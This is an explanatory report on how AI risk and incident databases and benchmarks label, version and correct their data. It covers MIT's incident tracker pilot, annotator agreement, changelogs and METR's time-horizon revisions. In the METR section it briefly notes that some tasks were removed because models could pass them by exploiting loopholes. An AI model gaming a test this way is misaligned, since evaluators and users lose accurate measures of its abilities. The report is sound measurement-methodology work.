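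The team compared labels from Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using, and seven possible replacements with the consensus labels for five taxonomies. The harm severity taxonomy has ten ratings per incident, one for each type of harm. The EU AI Act taxonomy gives the incident's regulatory risk level. The causal taxonomy has three ratings, which cover what caused the harm, whether it was intentional and when it arose. The other two are MIT's domains and subdomains.

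| Taxonomy | Ratings per reviewer | Agreement between the reviewers (quadratic weighted kappa) | Models with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | 0.31 | Several matched or beat the reviewers' agreement |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | 0.56 | Four of eight scored below chance |
| Causal | 30 | Not ordered | All beat the reviewers' agreement |
| Domain | 10 | Not ordered | Most were close to it |
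| Subdomain | 10 | Not ordered | Those that fell short did so by about one incident |

For the three taxonomies without an order, the team used the percentage of exact matches instead of kappa.

The four models that scored below chance on the EU AI Act were Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B. Across all the models and instructions tested, 43% of the errors overstated the risk and 57% understated it. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in a total, so the tracker's 35% for "high risk" could be roughly right even if many individual labels are wrong. But 10 incidents are too few to tell how fully the errors cancel out.

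To improve the results, the team had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where the models had disagreed with the reviewers, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. The team tested each clarification separately and then all of them together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five taxonomies.

The team also ran each model three times on the same incidents to see how often it repeated its own answer. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94%, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. Yet Haiku was among the three models that most clearly beat the reviewers' agreement on severity.

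### How far to trust the pilot

The comparison with human reviewers favors the models because the team compared each model with the consensus but compared the reviewers with each other, and both reviewers make mistakes. If each reviewer answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will agree with each other 68% of the time. A model that is also right 80% of the time will agree with a perfect consensus 80% of the time, so it will seem better than the reviewers even though it is equally accurate. The standard was also low on severity, where the reviewers' agreement with each other was only 0.31.

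The sample is also tiny, at only 10 incidents. For the taxonomies with one rating per incident, changing a single label moves the percentage of exact matches by 10 points, and weighted kappa can move further. This affects the bad results too, so some of the models that scored below chance might do better on another 10 incidents.

The improvement from the new instructions is weaker evidence still, because the team developed and tested them on the same 10 incidents. The clarifications addressed mistakes on those incidents, so they may help less on others. Choosing the best of several versions also favours those that scored well by luck. Suppose six versions would each get 60% of incidents right in the long run. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets eight or more out of 10 is about two in three. Real versions tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that chance,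 but the best version's score will still usually overstate its accuracy. Opus 4.6 also wrote the clarifications, so they may suit it better than other models.

The team acknowledges the small sample and plans a study with more incidents. It will hold back some human-reviewed incidents when developing the instructions and use them to check performance. It also plans to reclassify every report in the tracker with the new model and instructions.

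By mid-November 2026 the larger study had not appeared. On the tracker's main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative still said it had not completed a systematic validation. On the page for individual incidents it was more confident, saying that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article was "forthcoming". The pilot supports this claim, but only for 10 incidents.

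Other researchers are already using the labels. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 44,940 severity ratings from the tracker, 30 for each incident, to analyse how AI harms are concentrated. Many ratings even out random errors but not a systematic one. MIT warns that language models sometimes cluster their ratings in a narrow part of the scale, which could make severe and mild incidents look more alike than they are.

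### Larger tests on similar tasks

Several studies with larger samples of related material suggest that models can match people on broad questions, but that agreement often falls when the categories are finer or require more interpretation.

*Unmitigated?* (2026) studied how large companies describe AI risks in their documents. Kappa for whether a passage acknowledged any risk was 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and human coders, and 0.43 to 0.72 between the human coders themselves. The model then labelled the passages with MIT's 24 risks, but a human reviewer decided whether a company had acknowledged each risk after looking at all of the company's labels for it.

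*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) tested a model on 474 passages from company reports and found that its labels matched the reference labels less closely when the categories were finer. The overlap, meaning the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.73 for the general type of passage but 0.33 for ten categories of risk. The model also tagged 40 passages as describing actual harm, and all 40 tags were wrong. An overall score can therefore be good even when every label the model assigns in a rare category is wrong.

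Human annotators have similar trouble. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies how organisations respond to AI incidents, reports a kappa of 0.76 between two annotators, and of 0.84 and 0.88 between the model and each of them. But the annotators' kappa was only 0.17 for protections against conflicts of interest, one of the categories. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, researchers double-coded 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children and found acceptable agreement on the type of harm but only moderate agreement on how the AI had failed. This may be because news reports usually describe the harm in more detail than the technical cause. Causal labels were the easiest for the models in MIT's pilot, but the questions in MIT's causal taxonomy are simpler and have only a few possible answers each.

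A database that publishes counts by category should also publish agreement by category, not just one overall kappa, so that readers know which counts to rely on.

### Ways to settle a disagreement

When two labels differ, the annotators usually discuss the entry until they reach a consensus. CSET goes further at the AI Incident Database, where two annotators classify each incident independently, others review their work, and a random selection gets a final quality check before publication. Discussion often reveals that one person missed a fact or that a definition is unclear, and the team can then fix the definition for later entries. But the more senior or more stubborn annotator may win the argument. Keepers should calculate kappa from the labels as they were before the discussion, because the discussion is designed to end in complete agreement. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* calculates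 kappa this way.

Double coding takes a lot of time. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). At 20 minutes per reading, coding each one twice under a single taxonomy would take about 100 hours, before any discussion, and the database hosts several taxonomies. When Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper, only 214 of the more than 750 incidents had CSET's labels and 188 had labels for technical causes. In July 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* reported that nobody had applied any of the taxonomies to the full database.

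The tracker covers far more incidents because it uses a model to read them. A sensible compromise is to use software to label every incident and have two people code a random sample. If the true rate of agreement is 80%, a sample of 10 measures it to within about 25 percentage points, a sample of 100 to within 8, and a sample of 400 to within 4. Having two people code a hundred incidents would be a large improvement on the pilot, and a small team could manage the work.

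In adjudication, a third person settles disagreements between two annotators. For *RiskNet* (2026), two experts independently checked the labels of each of 2,285 incidents, and a third settled their disagreements. Kappa between the first two was 0.74. If a pair disagrees on a fifth of entries, adjudication adds only one reading for every five entries, and it avoids long discussions. But the adjudicator has the same incomplete reports as the annotators and can't supply the missing facts.

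Draft labels can also influence annotators. In *RiskNet*, a language model drafted the labels, so both experts may have left the same mistake in place, and the kappa of 0.74 may overstate how well they would agree without a draft. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, one person labelled the passages and the team then re-examined every disagreement with the model. This can't catch errors the person and the model both made.

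When a disagreement has no right answer, the database can keep both labels. The AI Incident Database publishes one CSET annotator's labels as a separate set. Similarly, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which checks a ranking of security weaknesses against 6,639 incidents, uses three language models to classify each incident and puts those on which they don't all agree into a separate tier. Recording the disagreement is honest but makes the totals harder to quote. If two annotators agree that 60 incidents belong in a category and only one of them adds another 25, the count is between 60 and 85. Most journalists will want a single number, so the database's keepers need to recommend one.

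When software classifies the entries, a cheaper option is to repeat the classification. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) had a model label each incident three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. This removes some random variation, but a model that misapplies a definition will probably make the same mistake all three times.

When categories overlap, choosing only one discards information. The MIT team suggests that future versions could score every domain for its relevance to an incident. A deepfake used in a bank fraud could then score high for malicious use and lower for misinformation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative already uses a model to rate government and other policy documents against each of its subdomains. The drawbacks are that shares no longer add up to 100% and someone has to choose the score at which an incident counts towards a category. Lowering that threshold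 raises the totals even if no new incident has happened.

### When the company objects

The organisations named in an entry may also dispute its labels. A company might accept that its chatbot gave dangerous advice but reject the label "intentional". The AI Incident Database invites readers to report errors, and a company can do this too, but it isn't a formal appeal with a deadline, a separate decision-maker and a published result.

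The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (30 May 2025) tries to prevent such disputes by setting standards for the taxonomies the database accepts. Definitions should be clear enough to resolve disagreements about classification, and categories should describe incidents without blaming those involved. The policy strongly encourages examples and written guidance, and prefers organisations that will keep clarifying their taxonomy and applying it to new incidents. It doesn't require a test of agreement between annotators, although that would be the most direct way to check whether the definitions are clear enough.

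Companies often have technical facts that editors lack, and a formal appeal would give them a reason to disclose those facts. But companies also benefit from milder labels. A large company can pay staff to challenge every entry, while a person harmed by its product probably can't, so over time appeals could make the largest companies look safer than they are. To limit this, a database could let victims and outside researchers appeal on the same terms, accept only appeals that include evidence, and publish the old label alongside the new one with the reason for the change.

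### Adding a category to an existing database

A label that everyone agrees on can still go out of date when the taxonomy changes. In April 2025 MIT added a subdomain for multi-agent risks to its AI Risk Repository. These risks arise when AI systems interact, and include collusion between systems and failures that spread from one to another. The law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the update, *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, linked the addition to recent research on how AI agents interact. By then the repository had 1,612 entries, many of which coders had classified before the subdomain existed.

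A coder in 2024 might have put an entry about two pricing algorithms that learn to collude under "competitive dynamics" or "lack of capability or robustness". If nobody rereads it, it stays there, while a similar risk from a newer paper goes under "multi-agent risks". If 5 of 100 old entries and 5 of 50 new ones are about multi-agent risks, the share would appear to rise from zero to 10% unless the old entries were relabelled, when it actually rose from 5% to 10%.

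This problem may affect the published figures. Slattery and colleagues found multi-agent risks in 5% of 65 documents and later in 7% of 74, or roughly three documents and then five. At least part of the increase may be real, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists nine frameworks added in December, one of which discusses safety failures involving several agents. But it doesn't mention relabelling older entries. If some of those entries belong in the new subdomain, the true share is higher than 7%, and the topic is less neglected than it appears.

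Rereading every entry is the most reliable remedy. The repository has more than 1,600 short entries, so this would be tedious but possible. A faster method is to search the old entries for words such as "agents", "collusion" and "cascading" and reread only the matches, though this will miss entries that describe the same risk in other words. If the keepers can't do either, they should show the date when the category began and warn readers not to compare its totals before and after.

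Whichever they choose, they should keep each old label and record which version of the taxonomy it came from. MIT allows only one subdomain per risk, so moving an entry into "multi-agent risks" lowers the total for the subdomain it came from. Without a record of the change, a reader with last year's figure for "competitive dynamics" could mistake the drop for a correction. It also helps to give every category a unique identifier, as the AI Incident Database asks, because a category can then change its name or definition without being confused with another.

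Software makes relabelling much easier, but it can also change labels unrelated to the new category. If a model repeats its own answer 94% of the time, running it again on 1,600 incidents could change roughly 100 labels in a single taxonomy. At 69%, it could change about 500. MIT's plan to reclassify the whole tracker would change both the model and the instructions, so some trends may shift for reasons unrelated to the incidents. The team could measure this by publishing each incident's old and new labels, with a count of how many incidents moved from each category to every other.

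## Numbering versions and recording changes

When a total in a database changes between visits, readers need to know whether something happened in the world or only in the database. Maintainers can make this clear by numbering versions and keeping a changelog.

### What to write down for each change

A useful changelog line records the date, the entry affected, the old value, the new value, the reason, the person responsible, and whether any published conclusion changes. METR's March 2026 log line, for instance, lacked the old and new values.

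The lines below are for an imaginary incident tracker that begins March 2026 with 1,200 entries.

| Change | Sample changelog line |
|---|---|
| Addition | 3 March 2026. Entry 1201. Old: none. New: chatbot gives a patient a dangerous dose. Reason: reader's submission met the inclusion rules. Editor: R. Mehta. Total rises from 1,200 to 1,201. No conclusion changes. |
| Correction | 9 March 2026. Entry 884, incident date. Old: 12 May 2025. New: 12 May 2024. Reason: court filing shows that the news report had the wrong year. Editor: L. Brandt. Count for 2025 falls from 310 to 309; count for 2024 rises from 275 to 276. No conclusion changes. |
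| Merge | 17 March 2026. Entry 1102. Old: separate entry with four reports. New: redirects to entry 1067, which now holds the four reports. Reason: both describe the same crash. Editor: R. Mehta. Total falls from 1,201 to 1,200. No conclusion changes. |
| Removal | 24 March 2026. Entry 940. Old: deepfake of a mayor. New: removed. Reason: the video was genuine. Editor: L. Brandt. Total falls from 1,200 to 1,199. Conclusion changes: deepfakes fall from 61 to 60, level with voice scams, and are no longer the largest category. |

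A reader can use these lines to check that the total is 1,200 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1,199. The removal makes a headline false even though it affects only one entry, while a much larger batch of corrections might leave every headline true. To fill in the last part of the line reliably, keepers need to list the claims they have published from the data and check that list after each change.

Naming the editor in each line of the change log lets readers ask about a decision, and it lets the team find that editor's other decisions if the editor turns out to have misread a rule. When software makes the change, the line should identify the model, the version of its instructions and the person who approved the run. If a maintainer relabels a whole database or recalculates every score on a leaderboard, one line for the batch is enough, as long as it links to a file with the old and new value of each entry.

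At the AI Incident Database, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to correct errors transparently and to leave a note on an incident record whenever they change what it covers. These notes help readers of that record, but anyone comparing this year's total with last year's would have to open every record to find them. A database therefore also needs a central log of changes.

### Four releases of the AI Risk Repository

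The MIT AI Risk Initiative numbers the releases of its AI Risk Repository, and each release adds risks from more frameworks (documents that list or classify AI risks). The table combines the release history in the initiative's Version 4 announcement with the totals published at each stage.

| Release | Frameworks added | Frameworks in all | Risks added | Sum of the additions | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
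| Version 1, August 2024 | 43 | 43 | about 770 | 770 | about 770 |
| Version 2, December 2024 | 13 | 56 | about 300 | 1,070 | over 1,000 |
| Version 3, April 2025 | 9 | 65 | about 600 | 1,670 | 1,612 |
| Version 4, December 2025 | 9 | 74 | about 200 | 1,870 | over 1,700 |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative still listed the Version 4 totals on the repository's main page in June 2026, so it had apparently not yet released a fifth version.

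The framework counts add up exactly. The risk counts add up to about 1,870, which is literally "over 1,700", though most people would describe it as over 1,800. Rounding could explain the whole gap. If the last three releases added 280, 562 and 160 risks, each number would round to the published one, Version 3 would have exactly 1,612 risks, and Version 4 would have 1,772. But the team could also have deleted or merged some entries, and the published figures fit either explanation. The units add to the uncertainty, because the announcement gives additions in "risk categories" and the total in "coded risks".

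The Version 4 announcement also contains two different totals. It lists over 1,700 risks near the top, but a general description of the project lower down lists "over 1,600 risks extracted from 65 published frameworks". Version 3 had 65 frameworks, so somebody probably reused an old paragraph without updating it. A journalist who copied that sentence would have cited a December 2025 page for a figure from April.

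Better records would have prevented both problems with little effort. The team could publish an exact count with each release and show the calculation: previous total, plus additions, minus removals and merges. Anyone can count the rows in the current spreadsheet, but that doesn't show how the total changed. The team could also attach the version number to every total. A statement such as "1,612 risks from 65 frameworks (Version 3)" would have been out of date in December but still true.

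According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), the spreadsheet includes a public list of every framework that reviewers considered, whether or not they included it. Readers can use this list to check inclusion decisions, but it doesn't cover later edits to risks already in the database.

The number of additions also doesn't measure new research, because a version can add older work. Of the nine frameworks added in Version 4, four date from 2025, four from 2024, and one, a British government paper, from 2023. The 13 added in Version 2 go back as far as 2018. Each entry therefore needs both its source's publication date and the date it was added to the database, and anyone plotting the growth of the field should use the publication date.

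### Merging duplicate records

The AI Incident Database keeps a shared list of entities, which include companies, people, AI systems, and groups such as "law firms". Each incident links to the entities that built the system, used it or suffered harm. Duplicates build up when one editor enters an abbreviation and another enters the full legal name.

Atherton and McGregor describe how editors merge duplicate records. An editor picks which record to keep and which to delete, either by hand or from a list of pairs with similar names. After the editor confirms, the software updates every link to the deleted record to point to the one that was kept. The old identifier also redirects there, so old citations and bookmarks still work. Retired incident numbers can redirect in the same way.

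Suppose the database has 40 incidents under "Acme Robotics" and 12 under "Acme Robotics Inc.", and three incidents link to both. After the two entries are merged, Acme has 49 incidents and may rise several places in a ranking of companies without any new incidents. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers about this and advise them to record the date of their export when they analyse entities.

Editors can't undo a merge through the ordinary interface. The software rewrites the links so that all 49 incidents lead to the same record and no longer show which name each used before. If the two names belonged to different companies, separating them may require recovering data from the underlying database. Atherton and McGregor tell editors who suspect a bad merge to stop and preserve the affected identifiers, because creating new records to repair the damage can make it worse.

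Similar names are weak evidence that two records are duplicates. A company may share most of its name with its product or its parent company, and two countries may both have a "Ministry of Education". Editors should therefore compare the incidents under both names before merging the records. For unusually consequential merges, Atherton and McGregor also advise saving the identifiers, the names and one representative incident. Saving the full list of incidents under each name would be safer, since it takes little space and would let somebody reverse the merge by hand.

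After the merge, editors check that the old address redirects properly and look at several of the affected incidents. They also try to remove chains of redirects. If A redirects to B and an editor later merges B into C, A should redirect straight to C.

### Numbered releases or continuous editing

MIT publishes the repository in numbered releases, while editors change the AI Incident Database continuously and save copies of it. Numbered releases make it easier for two people to confirm that they are using the same data. But a mistake found the day after a release stays in place until the next one, and the repository's next release after Version 3 took eight months. If the maintainers fix the mistake without changing the version number, "Version 3" refers to two different datasets.

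Continuous editing gets corrections to readers at once, but it leaves the date as the only label for a version of the database, and a date can be ambiguous when there are many edits in a day. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use saved copies to find patterns, but to confirm anything important on the live site before changing it, because the copy may be out of date.

Most keepers could combine the two by editing a working copy continuously and publishing a numbered snapshot every month. A move from 4.1 to 4.2 could mean new or corrected entries under the same rules, and a move from 4.2 to 5.0 could mean that the inclusion rules or the taxonomy changed. Readers would then know that they can compare totals between 4.1 and 4.2 but should be careful when comparing 4.2 with 5.0.

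Editing rules need their own version numbers. Atherton and McGregor number and date their editing guide, list what changed in Version 2, and ask people who cite it to include the version. Under Version 2, editors should name the AI system involved in a new incident where the evidence supports it, but they don't have to research a missing system when they revise an old incident for another reason. A count of incidents by system therefore mixes records made under different rules, and the older records are more likely to be missing the system.

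### One permanent identifier or several

Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, found that medical journal publishers differ on whether an updated review is the same publication or a new one. The decision matters because each publication usually gets its own DOI, a permanent identifier that still leads to the work if its web address changes.

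| Publisher | What happens to the DOI | How readers learn about an update |
|---|---|---|
| The BMJ | All versions share one | A reader's note in the abstract has the update number and explains how to find earlier versions |
| Cochrane | Each version gets the same review number with a different ending | The ending, such as "pub5", shows which update it is |
| F1000 | Each version gets the same stem with a different ending | The title also includes the version number |
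| PLOS | A major update gets a new one | Minor updates appear as comments on the earlier version |
| medRxiv, a preprint server | Versions share one until a journal publishes the review; a later major update gets a new one | The page has a version history |

*Annals of Internal Medicine* has much the same policy as PLOS but publishes minor updates as letters. Each journal's editors decide which updates are minor, so the same change could receive a new DOI at one journal and be posted as a comment at another.

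If all versions share one DOI, an old citation takes readers to the current evidence but doesn't identify the version the writer used. A separate DOI for each version solves that problem but can leave readers on an outdated version. The six versions of Heron and colleagues' own review of Covid infections without symptoms have four DOIs: one for the first three preprints, one for a journal article, one for another preprint and one for a second article. From the fifth version on, the team no longer combined the studies into a single estimate because their results differed too much. A reader who finds the first article with no link to later versions would miss this change. Unlinked versions can also look like an attempt to publish the same work twice.

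In Cochrane's scheme, each DOI has a shared part that identifies the review and an ending that identifies the version, which avoids most of these problems. The scheme would suit AI safety trackers well, especially those whose figures appear in government reports.

F1000 adds a short summary of changes. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (2023) is a living review of software that pulls facts out of medical studies. Its heading includes "version 2", followed by the review's previous title. A box near the top lists the changes: 23 new papers, two new authors and one departing author, a renamed table, and a quality checklist cut from 17 items to six. The review also reports results for the new papers separately. Program code was available for 19% of the papers in version 1 and 87% of the 23 new ones, bringing the overall figure to 39%.

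Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues (2025) published version 3 under the same title. The number of papers rose from 76 to 117, and the number with available code rose from 30 to 49. This raised the overall share with available code from 39% to 42%, and they describe the trend in sharing as similar to before. But if the 76 older papers kept their labels, only 19 of the 41 new ones (46%) had available code, compared with 87% in the previous batch. Readers can work this out only because both versions are still available and have exact counts.

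Version 3 also describes a failure in the search. The team's software had been checking for new papers every day, but its automated searches of PubMed, a medical index, no longer matched manual ones. The team stopped using the software, adjusted the search and reran it from July 2021 to pick up anything it had missed. Without that explanation, a reader might assume that older papers found late were new research.

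### What medical reviewers should report with each version

PRISMA is a widely used checklist of what a systematic review should report. Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024), in *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, added four items for living reviews:

- the planned schedule for searching and updating, and any plan for stopping
- changes to the methods since the previous version
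- changes to the results since the previous version
- the authors of each version and what they did

They also call for each version to include the word "living" and the version number in its title, cite the previous version, and state its funding and competing interests. In an AI safety database, these disclosures would show whether a company began paying for the work before or after an entry about that company changed.

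If the methods or results haven't changed, the authors should state that too. Returning readers can then skip those parts, knowing that the authors checked for changes and didn't just leave them unmentioned. Under changes to results, authors list the new studies and explain any change in a study's status, such as dropping one they had included.

Akl and colleagues ask authors to list only the changes since the last version, because a cumulative list would be long to write and read. Anyone who has missed several versions therefore has to read each list in turn. A database can avoid this trade-off because software can compare any two snapshots and list the changes automatically.

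Akl and colleagues ask reviewers who change their methods to state whether they applied the new methods to the studies already in the review. They give published examples for most of their requests but found none for this one, so medical reviewers apparently seldom report it. Maintainers of AI databases face the same question whenever they add a category or rewrite the instructions for a model.

Between versions, the authors should publish a dated notice on whether the review is still active, when the next version should appear, and which eligible studies they have found but not yet included. A tracker could easily publish a similar list of incidents that an editor has not yet reviewed.

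The checklist is based on expert opinion. Akl and colleagues invited 76 people, 67 of whom joined the panel, and used 66% agreement as a guide for including an item. The checklist was also designed mainly for reviews of medical treatments. Still, most of it would apply to a database of AI risks with little change, and a maintainer could adopt it without waiting for a journal to require it.

### Versions on arXiv and its rule on reviews

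Many AI papers first appear on arXiv, a free preprint server with a stricter version system than most databases have. According to arXiv's help page *Submission Version Availability*, every replacement or withdrawal creates a new numbered version, and earlier versions stay public. An identifier without a version number leads to the newest version, and one ending in "v2" leads to the second.

On arXiv, authors can't edit even the comments on a published paper without creating a new version. arXiv explains in *To replace an article* that an edit under the old date would in effect be backdated, which people could abuse. The only exceptions are details added later, such as a journal reference or a DOI. arXiv also asks authors to explain each replacement, because readers who get no explanation "will generally assume the worst".

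An author who combines two papers replaces one with the combined text and withdraws the other, leaving a note with the combined paper's identifier. Both original texts remain in the version histories, so anyone can still read them. The AI Incident Database handles merges differently.

arXiv lists updates to a living review only as versions of the original submission, even if that is several years old, and it leaves revisions after version 5 out of its daily emails. A review updated every quarter would drop out of the emails after 15 months, so its authors need their own mailing list or website to announce new versions.

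Starting a living review on arXiv has also been harder since October 2025. In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. According to 404 Media, arXiv said it was enforcing existing rules more strictly because language models had made such papers quick to write.

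The rule may target the wrong papers. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) found that machine-written text was more common in reviews than in other papers. But because reviews are a minority, the estimated number of machine-written papers was almost six times higher among the other papers. The study also estimated that the rule could halve the Computers & Society category, which covers the social effects of computing. The lost papers would probably include surveys of AI governance.

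Version 2 of the AI Risk Repository included several preprints that review earlier work, such as *Ten hard problems in artificial intelligence we must get right*. If arXiv's moderators classed a paper like that as a review today, it would have to pass peer review before arXiv would accept it, and a database that relied on arXiv would pick it up later or miss it.

A new living review faces the same delay, even though it is meant to be current. If moderators also want proof of peer review for each update, the arXiv version could fall permanently behind the one on the authors' website. Stanford researchers can avoid the wait by getting a DOI from the Stanford Digital Repository, which is advertised to authors affected by the rule. Other teams could look for a similar service.

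arXiv has since introduced a limit on submissions as well. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and announced new limits from 1 October. Avasthi (2026), who opposes them, gives the limit as two submissions per person each month, including rejected ones. A quarterly review would stay within it even if new versions counted as submissions, but a weekly one would not.

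## Correcting scores and estimates when tests, methods or facts change

A leaderboard score can change while the model it describes stays the same. There are four common reasons:

- The maintainers add new test items, which may be harder or easier than the old ones.
- They repair a faulty item, such as a task with confusing instructions or a scoring program that accepts wrong answers.
- They change the formula that turns raw results into a score.
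- Somebody discloses a fact that the maintainers had only estimated, such as how much computation a company used to train a model.

A changelog can show why scores changed, but readers also need to know how much each cause changed them. METR's time horizon is a useful example because its tasks and formula both changed within a year, and METR published enough data to separate some of the effects.

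### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR gives AI models and skilled people the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. When it has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate, as it did for 29% of the tasks, according to Fithian. Each model attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails.

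METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and the slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

The same curve gives an 80% horizon. The model's odds of success are (h/t)^β, and an 80% chance means odds of four to one. Solving for t gives:

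80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For a model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. If β were 0.9, it would be about 2.6 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliable they are on short tasks.

The curve has a fixed shape that real results don't always follow. *How to game the METR plot*, an early critique, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated the model's horizon at 59 minutes in March 2025, yet it succeeded on almost 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours. It failed all tasks between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The critique objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 samples.

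When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted success curve shallower, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve was steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon to over two hours.

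### New and repaired tasks in version 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its test, which had 170 tasks, with version 1.1, which has 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition, the estimate of how long people take, or both for another 53. METR generally changed or removed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had errors, or a model could easily pass by exploiting a loophole. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31.

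Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. Older models' estimates fell, by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. Although neither model had changed, Opus 4.5's horizon went from about 54 times to about 91 times as long as that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

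The trend therefore became steeper, with the doubling time for models released since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

METR also switched its testing software from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran some models on both systems to find out how much the switch mattered. The table gives their horizons in minutes.

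| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not in this comparison | 320 |

For Opus 4.5, the new software lowered the horizon by 19 minutes, and the new tasks then raised it by 50. Both changes include random variation between runs, and the software's effect isn't constant. It lowered o3's horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks but didn't change it on the new ones. Subtracting a fixed amount from an old score therefore wouldn't correct it for the change of software.

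METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and others had been far from the frontier when they came out. For the long-run trend since 2019, METR combined the new estimates with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and got the same doubling time as before, about 196 days. Both trends use the same earliest points, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

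Old figures can also remain on the page itself. In August, METR still listed GPT-5's time horizon as around 2 hours 17 minutes in its FAQ, although the January estimate under version 1.1 was more than an hour longer.

### The formula mistake

METR's correction of 3 March 2026 fixed an error in its curve fitting and involved no new tasks or runs. METR had meant to choose the values of h and β that best fit each model's results, but it later explained that its software was also subtracting a penalty, the square of β, from the measure of fit. This regularization had no good justification and made every curve slightly too shallow.

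The effect depended on how capable the model was. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so most of its data come from tasks shorter than its horizon. If the curve fitted to those data is too shallow, it falls to 50% success at too long a task length, which overestimates the horizon. For a weak model, most of the data come from tasks longer than its horizon, so the same error underestimates it. The 80% horizons were generally too short for all models.

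Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.6 lost the full 20%, its horizon would have been about 15 hours before the correction. METR could recalculate every model's horizon from existing results, so a change of formula is much easier to handle than a change of tasks.

METR then tested other reasonable choices in its analysis to see what else could move the scores.

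| Alternative choice | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| A different shape of curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Only the private tasks | Mostly within 5–10%, but Opus 4.6 falls 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| No task counted as longer than eight hours | Down by 10–15% |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | Down by perhaps 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60% |

Most of these choices lower the horizon, so the published figures for recent models are more likely to be too high than too low. The resulting estimates generally stay inside METR's confidence intervals, but those are very wide, often a factor of two in each direction. METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than anything in the table.

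Opus 4.6's 40% drop on private tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. METR notes that Opus 4.6 is especially good at tasks of that type, and suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. Another possible explanation is that Opus 4.6 had seen the public tasks during training, but when METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of them.

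The noise in task lengths is also large. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are likely to be overestimates, because tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to end up in that group. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models in particular.

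### When the tasks are too easy

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded version 1.1 as "nearly saturated", meaning the best models passed almost every task in it.

On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. A model that passes nearly all the tasks could have a horizon of 20 hours or 100, and the number METR reported would depend largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

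METR kept the score and labelled it unreliable, which is better than hiding it or publishing it without comment. Readers could still learn that the model was beyond the test's range. But anyone who copied only the number would have lost the most important fact about it, that it was unreliable.

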